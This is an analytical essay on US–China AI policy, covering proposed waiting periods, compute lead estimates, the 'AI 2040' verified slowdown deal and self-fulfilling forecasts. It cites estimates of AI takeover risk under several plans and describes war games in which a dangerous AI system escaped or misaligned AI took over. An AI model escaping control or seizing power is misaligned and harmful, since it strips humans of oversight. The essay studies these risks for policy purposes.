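4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. The agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety measures had improved to match.

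Amodei did not propose values for the thresholds. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws. He also disagreed with Ball about lawsuits, arguing that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

The law is based on the expectation that some American labs won't take these precautions voluntarily. Amodei says that a single company that refuses could endanger the public. The law is also based on the expectation that China will keep going, but that the United States can hold it back in other ways. Amodei would combine the law with tighter chip controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. In the September essay, he also called for coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", so his advice does not depend on their agreement.

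Whether the lead could cover the waiting periods depends on how often labs produce a much stronger model. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each wait delayed progress by its full length, two or three waits would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could continue with older models, and Chinese labs might slow down too. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new frontier models, but there is no experience yet with a delay as long as the one Amodei wants to require.

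Amodei's critics disagree about which part of his forecast is wrong. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would control AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that some safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is safer than Amodei believes, and wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country joined it. The answer would show how much Amodei's opposition to a pause depends on his forecast about China and how much on his belief that labs can build AI safely.

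| Proposal | Prediction | Advice | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead | Chinese labs will fall back without American chips and models | Tighten export controls and stop distillation | Chinese labs keep pace under tighter controls |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals will find and disable any bid for dominance | Make no such bid, and keep the threats clear and stable | A project stays hidden or quickly recovers from attack |
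| Private governance | The great powers will not build a global system soon | License private auditors and protect certified labs from some lawsuits | The two governments begin negotiating enforceable limits |
| Resilience and transparency | States will abandon costly restraint | Inspect labs, strengthen defences and stay at the frontier | Inspectors can reliably verify limits on training |
| Slow down alone | Chinese labs will slow if American labs do | Restrain American labs without a treaty | Chinese labs advance just as fast without new American models |
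| Amodei's law | China will continue, but chip controls will keep it behind | Require tests and waiting periods, and tighten chip controls | China closes the gap during the waits |

These proposals differ more in their predictions than in their aims. For example, Koonin and mtslive both want America to keep its lead, but Koonin expects other countries to continue at full speed if America slows down. Most of the disagreement comes from different predictions about how fast China would catch up, whether Beijing wants a race, and whether Washington would enforce limits.

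### How fast China would catch up

According to ChinaTalk, the research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average. The real gap may be around two months longer, because American labs often delay releasing their best models. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a model that has learned from stronger models' answers.

We also need to know how far behind China would be without American models to follow. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese labs gain a little more by following in other ways, such as buying training data for much less a few months after American labs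 paid full price. It puts the gap at 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs couldn't follow at all.

These estimates suggest how long the American lead would last if American labs stopped or slowed down. If they stopped advancing and Chinese labs kept gaining as much from following them as they do now, Chinese labs would reach today's American level in about seven months. If Chinese labs gained nothing more from following, they would need 13 or 14 months. The actual time would probably be somewhere in between, because Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models but would eventually have no new ones to learn from. If American labs advanced at half speed, they would lose the lead in roughly 14 to 28 months.

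America's current lead is enough for Anthropic's six-week delay and probably for a few of Amodei's waiting periods, but nowhere near enough for a halt lasting decades. In September, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. If America slowed down a lot, its current lead might not last that long, but the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure through export controls would cover much more of that time. His call for tighter controls therefore supports his call for a slowdown, as long as America uses the extra lead for safety.

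A limit on computing power might also shorten the American labs' lead less than one would expect. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. Halving the American labs' computing power would then shorten their lead by about three months. This assumes that capabilities keep growing with computing power as they have in the past. If AI systems take over more of the research, each month of lead could become harder to recover.

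All of these estimates depend on how much Chinese labs can still copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data collected for distillation by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find workarounds. Models that write software are especially hard to protect because a customer can see the code and the steps the model takes, even if its reasoning is hidden, and can check whether the code works. In September, Alibaba ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, according to ChinaTalk.

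Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation have noticeably slowed Chinese progress within weeks. If the slowdown continues, it will support both the advice to stay ahead and the claim that Chinese progress depends on America. A few weeks is too short to tell, since labs release models irregularly. A Chinese lab could also catch up almost immediately if it obtained the stolen weights of a secret American model. A government that wants to slow its own labs should therefore help them improve their security first.

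On the evidence, a delay of several months looks much safer than Koonin suggests. But the evidence doesn't show that China would stop if America did, and nobody has tested whether it would, because American labs have not yet slowed down together.

### Whether Beijing wants a race

Chinese leaders want a strong AI industry. Anthropic cites tens of billions of dollars in state spending on AI and chips, and military writers who hope that AI will let China overtake the United States. But a government can want this without seeking to build superintelligence first at any risk. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes the idea of a race as an oversimplification of both countries' goals. Even Anthropic warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line, although it expects a long contest for advantage.

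Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the claim that China would carry on if America slowed down. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls that claim one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries. He may be right, but he is predicting a choice that Chinese leaders have not yet faced.

China's conduct in 2026 fits more than one explanation. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a major speech in July, days after the release of the powerful Kimi K3 model. A country seeking a decisive secret advantage would have little reason to let everyone download its best models. But open release spreads dangerous capabilities, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. *Kimi and Xi* considers three futures, in which Beijing lets companies release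 what they like, restricts the most dangerous models to selected users, or nationalises the industry. Holding back a commercially valuable model because it was dangerous would be much better evidence of Beijing's restraint than a speech.

Beijing's choice may also depend on how America slows down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before it raised the idea of a pause in June. Chinese officials who are also suspicious of Anthropic's motives might see Amodei's combination of slower American labs and tighter chip controls as an attempt to keep China behind, and spend even more on their own chips. But they would also have a reason to spend more if American labs kept racing, so an adviser should compare the two reactions.

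There are small signs of cooperation. In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline makes a misunderstanding less likely, but it demands very little of either side, so it is weak evidence that either would accept a limit on training.

The evidence doesn't justify a confident forecast that China will hold back or that it will race to build superintelligence. This uncertainty matters less for a short American delay, because the United States has a lead that could keep it from falling behind even if China did nothing in return. It matters much more for a long delay, which would probably require the kind of verified deal that some advisers recommend even though they think it unlikely.

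### Whether Washington would enforce limits

President Trump has so far preferred voluntary measures. Koonin recounts that Trump withdrew a draft order he feared would get in the way of American leadership, then in June issued a less ambitious one under which labs could choose to share models with federal evaluators. The September accord with leading companies was also voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself.

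The new Congress may want more. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 members of the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that it would be hard to get enough votes to override a veto without weakening the bill.

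Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. This is some evidence against Koonin's prediction that voters will not tolerate restraint, but people may support a rule in a survey and change their minds if it delays a medicine or costs them money. Koonin also argues that most public anger is about how companies use AI, such as in hiring and policing, rather than about frontier AI itself.

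Passing a law would not guarantee that anyone enforced it. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend development, but the secretary works for a president sceptical of such limits. Amodei's thresholds would depend on an agency willing to tell the country's most valuable companies to stop. An adviser who expects the administration not to use these powers might prefer rules that apply automatically, such as a fixed waiting period, over rules that require an official to act each time.

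Weak enforcement would also undermine the advice to stay ahead, which people sometimes present as the realistic alternative to regulation. Anthropic itself notes that federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China, and that export law does not stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in data centres outside China. Congress may have more success tightening chip controls than regulating labs, because both parties have pushed for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill, and a president is less likely to veto a bill that also funds the armed forces.

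US states could act if the federal government didn't. Ball designed his plan so that a state legislature could adopt it, and California and New York already have laws that require frontier labs to disclose safety information. Democrats now hold 30 governorships, and many of their candidates promised action on data centres and digital surveillance. But the Trump administration has been trying to override state AI laws since December 2025, and no state can control chip exports or negotiate with Beijing.

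## Recommending a US–China deal that its authors think unlikely

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that the federal government make a deal with China under which both countries slow AI development for about ten years. The authors don't expect this to happen, but they recommend it because they think the more likely courses are much more dangerous.

Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that they wrote the new scenario for American policymakers. They have some reason to hope that powerful people will read it, since Vice President JD Vance read their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

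### How the deal would work

In the scenario, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 election, and in 2029 the new president proposes cooperation with China. China accepts, partly because its leaders fear what America might do to them with superintelligence. Neither government trusts the other, so they start with crude measures that are easy to check. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres publicly declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power.

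Meanwhile, both countries stop training new models. Companies can still run existing ones, and each side fits devices in the other's data centres to check that nobody is training. Most other countries join within the year. In 2030, the members restart research under four rules:

1. **Limit the pace.** Regulators let AI advance gradually until 2035, when it matches the best human experts in every field. They then hold it there while researchers work out how to make more capable systems safe, which in the story takes until 2040.
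2. **Publish the research.** Companies disclose how they train their models and what their research data centres are doing. They keep customers' conversations private and don't release the models themselves.
3. **Spread AI widely.** Because research is public and nobody can race ahead, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
4. **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal fails, the computing capacity built since it began is destroyed.

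The fourth rule addresses a danger that the deal itself creates. Kokotajlo, the group's director, explains it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Suppose a country is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and agrees to wait. By 2033 it has many more chips, so if the deal collapses, it might be only a month away.

Under the deal, the United States would build its new data centres in a place that China could easily seize, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a place that the United States could easily seize, such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each owner would presumably wreck its chips to stop the other from taking them. New chips could also need a regular code from the rival government to keep working. Like the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the deal relies on threats to data centres, but the two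 governments would agree in advance on what each can destroy and try to avoid deaths.

Each government would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and the others could see what it allowed and complain, bargain or threaten. Destroying data centres would be a last resort, because the other side would probably destroy data centres in return and both economies would suffer.

The deal also doesn't depend on finding every chip. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's calculation that a secret project with about 1.5% of a country's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks such a project could succeed in two years should be even more frightened of the present race, in which companies with vastly more chips could succeed within months. This is a good answer to people who would rather keep racing, but it doesn't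 show that the deal would work, because a ten-year slowdown would also fail if a small project could succeed in two years.

The risk from secret projects is also one reason the authors don't recommend waiting much longer than ten years. Another is that arms control agreements often collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it.

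### The likelier alternatives

The authors compare their Plan A with several others. The plans are lettered much like Greenblatt's earlier tiers, but Plan B here includes sabotaging China. The table gives estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, as reported by Hamamoto. Lifland's probabilities of avoiding a takeover have been converted to takeover risk. The estimates are conditional on each plan being attempted from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five of the authors.

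| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Takeover risk | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China make a verified deal to slow down | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its labs through regulation, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
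| C | The leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Labs race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt frontier development for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, and the authors disagree widely. For Plan D, their estimates of takeover risk range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). But all five think Plan D is the most likely, and Lifland is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

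They are less sure that Plan A is better than Plan S. In a reply to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them wrote that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to break down eventually. If that happened after a complete halt, the race would restart with less progress on safety, because researchers would have had no new systems to study.

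Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the interview with Kokotajlo, give a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", slightly higher than the table's odds, perhaps because the description is looser. They also report that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, which he compares to Russian roulette. He and his co-authors published higher estimates of takeover risk under Plan A, ranging from 19% to 30%. He may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe, or he may have been thinking of a version of the plan that governments carry out well. On any of these figures, Kokotajlo and his co-authors are recommending a plan they consider both unlikely and very dangerous.

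### What the authors chose and what they predicted

Kokotajlo says that everything in *AI 2040* is a prediction "except for the key recommendations", and points readers to a supplement called "Plan A assumptions". The recommendations are the four rules and the steps for setting them up. The rest is what the authors think would happen if governments followed them.

*AI 2040* treats the two governments differently. It assumes that America makes only good decisions but has everyone else behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit. It is therefore less utopian than it looks, because it combines ideal advice for the US government with a forecast of how China would respond. China's acceptance of the deal is part of that forecast, so evidence about Chinese leaders can undermine it.

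Other details are harder to classify. In the story, the US government charges fees for computing power and robots and uses them to pay every American adult a dividend, which starts at $45,000 a year in 2032. People abroad get an average of $1,200. The authors recommend a dividend and some foreign aid, but they think a fair share for foreigners would be much larger and call the smaller share "a concession to political reality".

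Some predictions could be wrong without affecting the recommendation much. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that an economy could grow by 50% in a year, as America's does in the story. If he is right, the deal will appeal less to people who want AI to make them rich, but the reasons to fear a race will remain.

The prediction that superintelligence is coming soon matters far more. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz says that no one should want anything like Plan A unless they believe this. Kokotajlo thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Someone who doesn't expect this until 2045 has little reason to let China inspect American data centres in 2029.

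### Why recommend something unlikely

When people told Kokotajlo the deal was unrealistic, he agreed it was unlikely. But he thinks AI will keep changing what governments are willing to do, so "we should just advocate for the actions that we think are best". In his view, people in Washington know what is politically possible today but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years.

A deal's low probability is also a weaker objection to recommending it when much of the doubt comes from the reluctance of the person being advised. Suppose the deal has a 10% chance overall. The president could be 12.5% likely to propose it, with an 80% chance of success once proposed. Or the president could be 80% likely to propose it, with only a 12.5% chance of success because China is very unlikely to agree. The president decides whether to propose the deal, and so mostly needs to know how likely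 it is to succeed once proposed. Recommending it is therefore excellent advice in the first case but may be a waste of time in the second. Kokotajlo tentatively thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, which makes the first case somewhat more plausible.

Even a small increase in an unlikely plan's chances can be valuable. On Lifland's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers total takeover risk by 0.47 points, while shifting it to Plan C+ lowers the risk by 0.20 points. An advocate choosing between them should therefore campaign for Plan C+ only if the same effort would raise its chances more than 2.35 times as much. That may well be true, since Plan C+ doesn't need China's agreement, but it doesn't follow just from Plan C+ being likelier to begin with.

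Another reason is that a detailed ideal gives people a standard for judging other proposals. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the scenario, says that Kokotajlo described Plan A to him as a floor. When a politician proposes to ban data centres or weaken safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether the result would be at least as good as Plan A. They can do this even if nobody adopts the plan, but it works less well if the plan is impossible, because a politician can then fairly reply that no proposal could meet that standard.

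The plan may also be useful in a crisis, when governments suddenly want to act and have little time to think. Kokotajlo's examples of such sudden changes include the Trump administration, which went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a halt to one deployment of Claude, and the US–Soviet alliance, which seemed out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. His group has run about 100 role-playing war games. In a fair number of them, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI, but usually only after a dangerous system had escaped. These results are a reason to prepare a plan early, though the chance to use it may come too late.

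About ten of the games began with the two countries already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is some evidence that the deal would help if countries agreed to it, although the players and rules came from the people who designed the plan. It is little help in judging whether a deal is achievable, because the organisers assumed the hardest step.

### Whether part of the plan would help

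The authors also want the US government to take steps that don't depend on China. It could track AI chips, pay for research on verification devices, require more openness from labs, protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand AI. These steps would all prepare for a deal, and most would be useful without one.

Some parts of Plan A could do harm by themselves. Tom Davidson, another critic of the scenario, worries about letting computing power grow while regulators hold back better algorithms. If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, the race would restart with far more chips than before. The data centres could easily survive, because a government might be unwilling to wreck its own economy to punish a rival for something that would probably turn out fine. Davidson would instead limit computing power and let algorithms improve, because new data centres take a long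 time to build.

Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative" but prefers his own version, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects the most worrying failures to come from new kinds of AI rather than more copies of familiar ones. Extra computing power would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods.

Kokotajlo recalls roughly two war games in which players adopted only part of the plan. They restricted computing power but left out the open research, so after several years they had learned little about making AI safe. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. Lipsey and Lancaster's warning about meeting only some of the conditions for the best outcome applies here. An adviser who recommends Plan A because part of it might pass should say which parts are safe to adopt separately. Chip tracking is probably safe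 on its own, but a large increase in computing power without a reliable way to reverse it probably isn't.

### Whether too much has to go right

Kokotajlo himself thinks that a major deal with China, a serious slowdown of the labs and fully open research are each unlikely, and that the last is probably the least likely. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that, by the group's own assessment, many of the verification systems the deal needs don't exist yet, and some of the main work hasn't begun or is behind schedule. Yet in the story, governments go from prototypes to checking nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years. The group also estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years.

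Multiplying the chances of a plan's steps as if they were independent can understate the plan's chances, because the same events could make several steps easier. Suppose that America must propose the deal, China must accept it, and engineers must build the verification systems in time. If each step had an independent 30% chance, the deal would have a 2.7% chance. But an incident frightening enough to make America propose the deal might raise each of the other chances to 70%, and the deal would then have a 14.7% chance. These numbers are illustrative, but someone could similarly doubt every step and still give the deal odds within the authors' range.

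The authors use the story to test the plan. They call this "scenario scrutiny", and they think most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable when someone tries to write a believable account of how they would succeed. Friedman replies that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He is right about the American president's decision, which the authors assume. But the story can still test what happens afterwards, such as whether inspectors could find hidden chips, and that is useful for anyone preparing for a president who might agree to the deal.

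### Whether either government would agree

Friedman's main objection is that a shared danger doesn't give two rivals terms that both can accept. Under the deal, China would gain access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as a way to keep China behind. Better verification would help each side check whether the other is keeping the deal, but it wouldn't make the terms attractive.

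*AI 2040* tries to avoid this by letting the United States keep part of its advantage. In the story, the United States gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20%, and other countries share the rest. This gives the United States more than Friedman's summary suggests, but possibly less than a president who expects to win the race would demand.

Kokotajlo offers Washington three reasons to accept, and says that any one of them should be enough:

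- America might lose control of superintelligent AI.
- A president or chief executive might use it to become a dictator.
- Other countries might start a war rather than let America get it first.

The second reason could appeal to officials who aren't worried about misaligned AI, since people who want America to beat China usually also want America to remain a democracy. Friedman points out that even a willing president would need more than an election victory, because Congress controls spending, courts protect companies' property, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

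Kokotajlo accepts that China would probably refuse a deal today. He thinks its leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. He expects them to change their minds if they see more alarming incidents, or if they realise a shortage of chips will keep them behind until America has superintelligence. Friedman replies that China's leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that the Communist Party fully controls to stronger AI that foreigners can inspect.

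Fear of losing the race is a poor basis for a deal because it gives the two countries reasons to sign at different times. China will be most interested when it is far behind, which is when America will feel least need to make concessions. Fear of losing control of AI could persuade both at once. Plan A's prospects therefore depend heavily on whether evidence of that danger convinces both governments.

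Chip smuggling could ruin a deal even if both governments wanted one. If Beijing doesn't know where all the smuggled chips in China are, it can't prove it has declared them all. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce America's export controls properly or repeal them. Anthropic also wants stricter enforcement, but mainly to keep China behind in AI.

### An ideal mixed with concessions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the group paid to criticise drafts of the scenario, calls the result an "optimistic forecast". His first criticism is that readers can't tell which features the authors want, which they merely accept, and which they dislike but included for realism.

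Ngo's main example is the ending, in which people hand control of the world to AI systems in 2040. The authors may think this is the best possible outcome, or only the best one that seems realistic. Ngo wants a much slower handover, because in the story AI goes from barely trusted to in charge within about two years, too quickly for most people to understand and consent to the change. He also doubts that anyone really wants the five centuries of progress in five years that the scenario describes.

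Ngo's deeper worry is the effect on political debate. If the authors chose a fast timetable because they thought a slower one was impossible, politicians may conclude that even people who fear AI want it to move that fast. A slower and better timetable would then look extreme. He advised the authors to remove every date after the start of the deal, since nobody can know how quickly safety research will progress or what voters will want.

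Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He says he feels "a bit bad" that readers can't easily separate the ideal from the concessions, and that the group could have been clearer. The authors wanted recommendations that a government might conceivably adopt, and chose the best of those rather than the most likely. Alexander says the superintelligence arrives soon after the handover only for the sake of the story, and that if AI systems asked for time until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time.

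That is a sensible position, but it supports Ngo's criticism, because the title contains a date that the authors would happily move by 60 years. The supplement on assumptions helps readers who find it, but many people will hear only the title and a one-sentence summary. The authors could have avoided much of the confusion by saying in the text whether they want, expect or merely tolerate each major feature.

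### Regulating at home first

Ngo also thinks the scenario relies too much on the idea of a race. Partly because of this criticism, Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which he considers more plausible and a better strategy.

He gives two main reasons. China is more likely to believe that America is serious if America has already made sacrifices than if it is racing while talking about slowing down. America would also get some protection immediately, which matters because a lab might make a dangerous breakthrough while diplomats are still negotiating.

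The group's first suggestions, which it calls tentative, appeared in August. Hamamoto lists four:

- The government could temporarily stop labs from improving their most capable models, including those they use internally.
- Labs could have to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
- Labs could use only older models to automate AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
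- Outside assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk.

Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that leading labs use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this share to about 10% would slow the race significantly. In July he had suggested a limit of 20%, which he guessed would slow progress by 25% to 50%, but said he had not thought it through in detail.

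ChinaTalk estimates that America's lead would last 14 to 28 months if it slowed to half speed, and twice as long if it slowed by 25%. Kokotajlo, like mtslive, expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese labs too. Either way, America would have at least a year to find out whether China would follow.

This order makes the advice depend much less on an unlikely event. A president could begin without China's consent, and the first step would be worth something even if China refused. But China would get part of what it wants before promising anything. Kokotajlo admits that this would help China a little, and suggests opening talks at the same time, aiming to agree within weeks on how China would slow down too. America could also promise to keep its strictest limits beyond a certain date only if China had adopted similar ones by then.

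### A treaty that asks for more

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work, published its own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It includes a full draft agreement that would postpone superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which might take decades. *AI 2040* aims for a pause of about a decade, although regulators could extend it if safety research took longer.

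The institute also accepts that governments won't adopt its agreement soon, and offers it as "an end goal for AI governance". It therefore proposes stages, each building on the one before, so that governments can act before they are ready for the whole treaty. Kokotajlo's new order similarly lets America begin alone. Friedman, who thinks *AI 2040* is unrealistic, also favours starting small, with crisis hotlines, limited inspections and concessions that either side can withdraw. He would treat Plan A as a distant possibility at the end of that process.

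Those who agree on small first steps still disagree about where those steps should lead. The institute's proposal is closer to Plan S, and Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like that if he were convinced that deals could stay stable for decades. Someone more pessimistic than he is about making AI safe might also prefer it, because ten years might not be enough.

The two goals can also require different decisions early on. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed dismantling the factories and machines that make advanced chips, so that if a halt failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them and train frontier models again. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter more if everyone else had stopped. Plan A would keep the factories running and build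 far more computing power than exists today. A government could track chips and send inspectors without choosing between these approaches, but it would have to choose before allowing a large new wave of data centres.

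## When a forecast changes the behaviour it predicts

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about labs or governments can change what it predicts, because the people it describes may read it. *AI 2040* puts the odds of its deal between the United States and China at 3–15%. An American official who reads those odds may decide not to waste time preparing for a deal, and a Chinese official may conclude that the Americans will never offer one. Either reaction would make the deal less likely.

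### Bank runs and elections

The sociologist Robert Merton described how a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His best-known example is a sound bank whose customers hear that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't turn its loans into cash quickly enough, and it fails. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the failure as proof. Merton also noted the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that fails because people react to it. For example, a forecast that a lab will miss its safety deadline may embarrass the lab into meeting it.

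Merton credited institutions such as deposit insurance, which the US government introduced in the 1930s, with stopping bank runs. Customers with insured deposits have little reason to run, whatever they think other customers will do. He did not expect anyone to stop runs by asking customers to be more trusting.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that it is often possible to publish a correct forecast even when people react to it. Simon used the example of an election. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate would get 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but that each point the forecast gives her above 50% lowers her vote by half a point, because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 56%, she gets 53%, but if the pollster publishes 54%, she gets 54% and the forecast is correct.

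The proof assumes that the result stays within fixed limits, as a vote share does, and that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, people's reactions then form an unbroken line from one edge to the other. That line must cross the diagonal where the forecast equals the result. The crossing is called a fixed point, and to find it the forecaster has to know how people will react.

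### Two forecasts that both come true

More than one forecast may be accurate once published. Suppose that labs cooperate 80% of the time if they expect cooperation to be at least 50% likely, and 10% of the time otherwise, and that they believe whatever the forecaster publishes. Forecasts of 80% and 10% would both be accurate, but a forecast of 30% would be too high and one of 60% too low.

Correct forecasts exist in this example even though the labs' behaviour jumps at 50%, which breaks one of the conditions of the proof. If the labs instead cooperated 10% of the time when they expected cooperation (because they could leave the effort to others) and 80% of the time when they didn't, any percentage the forecaster published would be wrong.

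The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between publishing an 80% and a 10% chance of cooperation, although the choice matters a great deal. If the risk of catastrophe is 5% when the labs cooperate and 15% when they don't, it averages 7% after the hopeful forecast and 14% after the gloomy one. The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasters, even slightly favours the gloomy forecast. It penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the labs cooperate and 0 if they don't. The average penalty is 0.16 for the 80% forecast and 0.09 for the 10% forecast, because the outcome is easier to predict when cooperation is rare.

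Computer scientists met the same problem in machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and three co-authors, studies models that change the data they predict. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model "performatively stable" if it is the best predictor of how people behave once they have reacted to it. It proves that repeatedly retraining a model on new data leads to a stable model if people's reactions are mild enough and the model's errors meet certain mathematical conditions. Stability concerns only how well the model predicts, so a stable model may still cause many defaults.

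The labs in the example react too abruptly for that proof to apply, but retraining would still lead to a stable forecast. A forecaster who started at 30% would see 10% cooperation, revise the forecast to 10%, and be right from then on. The record would not show that 80% cooperation had been possible. Likewise, the record of real labs that have never paused while expecting their rivals to carry on doesn't show whether more cooperation was possible.

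### When a race depends on expectations

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from those of describing AI development as a race. They worried that both the race and the description could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, and they looked for descriptions that would foster collaboration.

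Whether predicting a race can cause one depends on what each side would do if it expected the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side races whatever it expects, so a forecast of racing is correct but doesn't cause the race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a game in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A side that builds a powerful AI loses 1 unit, and if anyone builds one, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which everyone loses 10. If only one side builds and there is no disaster, that side takes 10 from the other. The table shows one side's expected payoff.

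| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 80% likely to hold back too. If both sides believed a published forecast of 70%, both would build, even though that forecast might sound encouraging. The numbers are invented, as Grace says. She wanted to show that people who worry about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down, partly because they assumed an arms race without checking the incentives.

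Grace also objects that people picture coordination as a treaty that everyone is tempted to break. Countries have slowed some valuable technologies without one. For example, she notes that hardly anyone pursues human cloning, although she knows of no explicit agreement between countries to avoid it. Cloning is a limited precedent for AI, because no government expects it to decide a war. But someone who predicted technology from competitive advantage alone would have expected more cloning.

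*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates. Each city wants the treasure its horse may contain, but the horse may be full of enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this doesn't show that it is wise. Grace thinks people who confuse what developers are doing with what is good for those developers end up assuming that rivals are committed to racing, and so give up on persuading those rivals.

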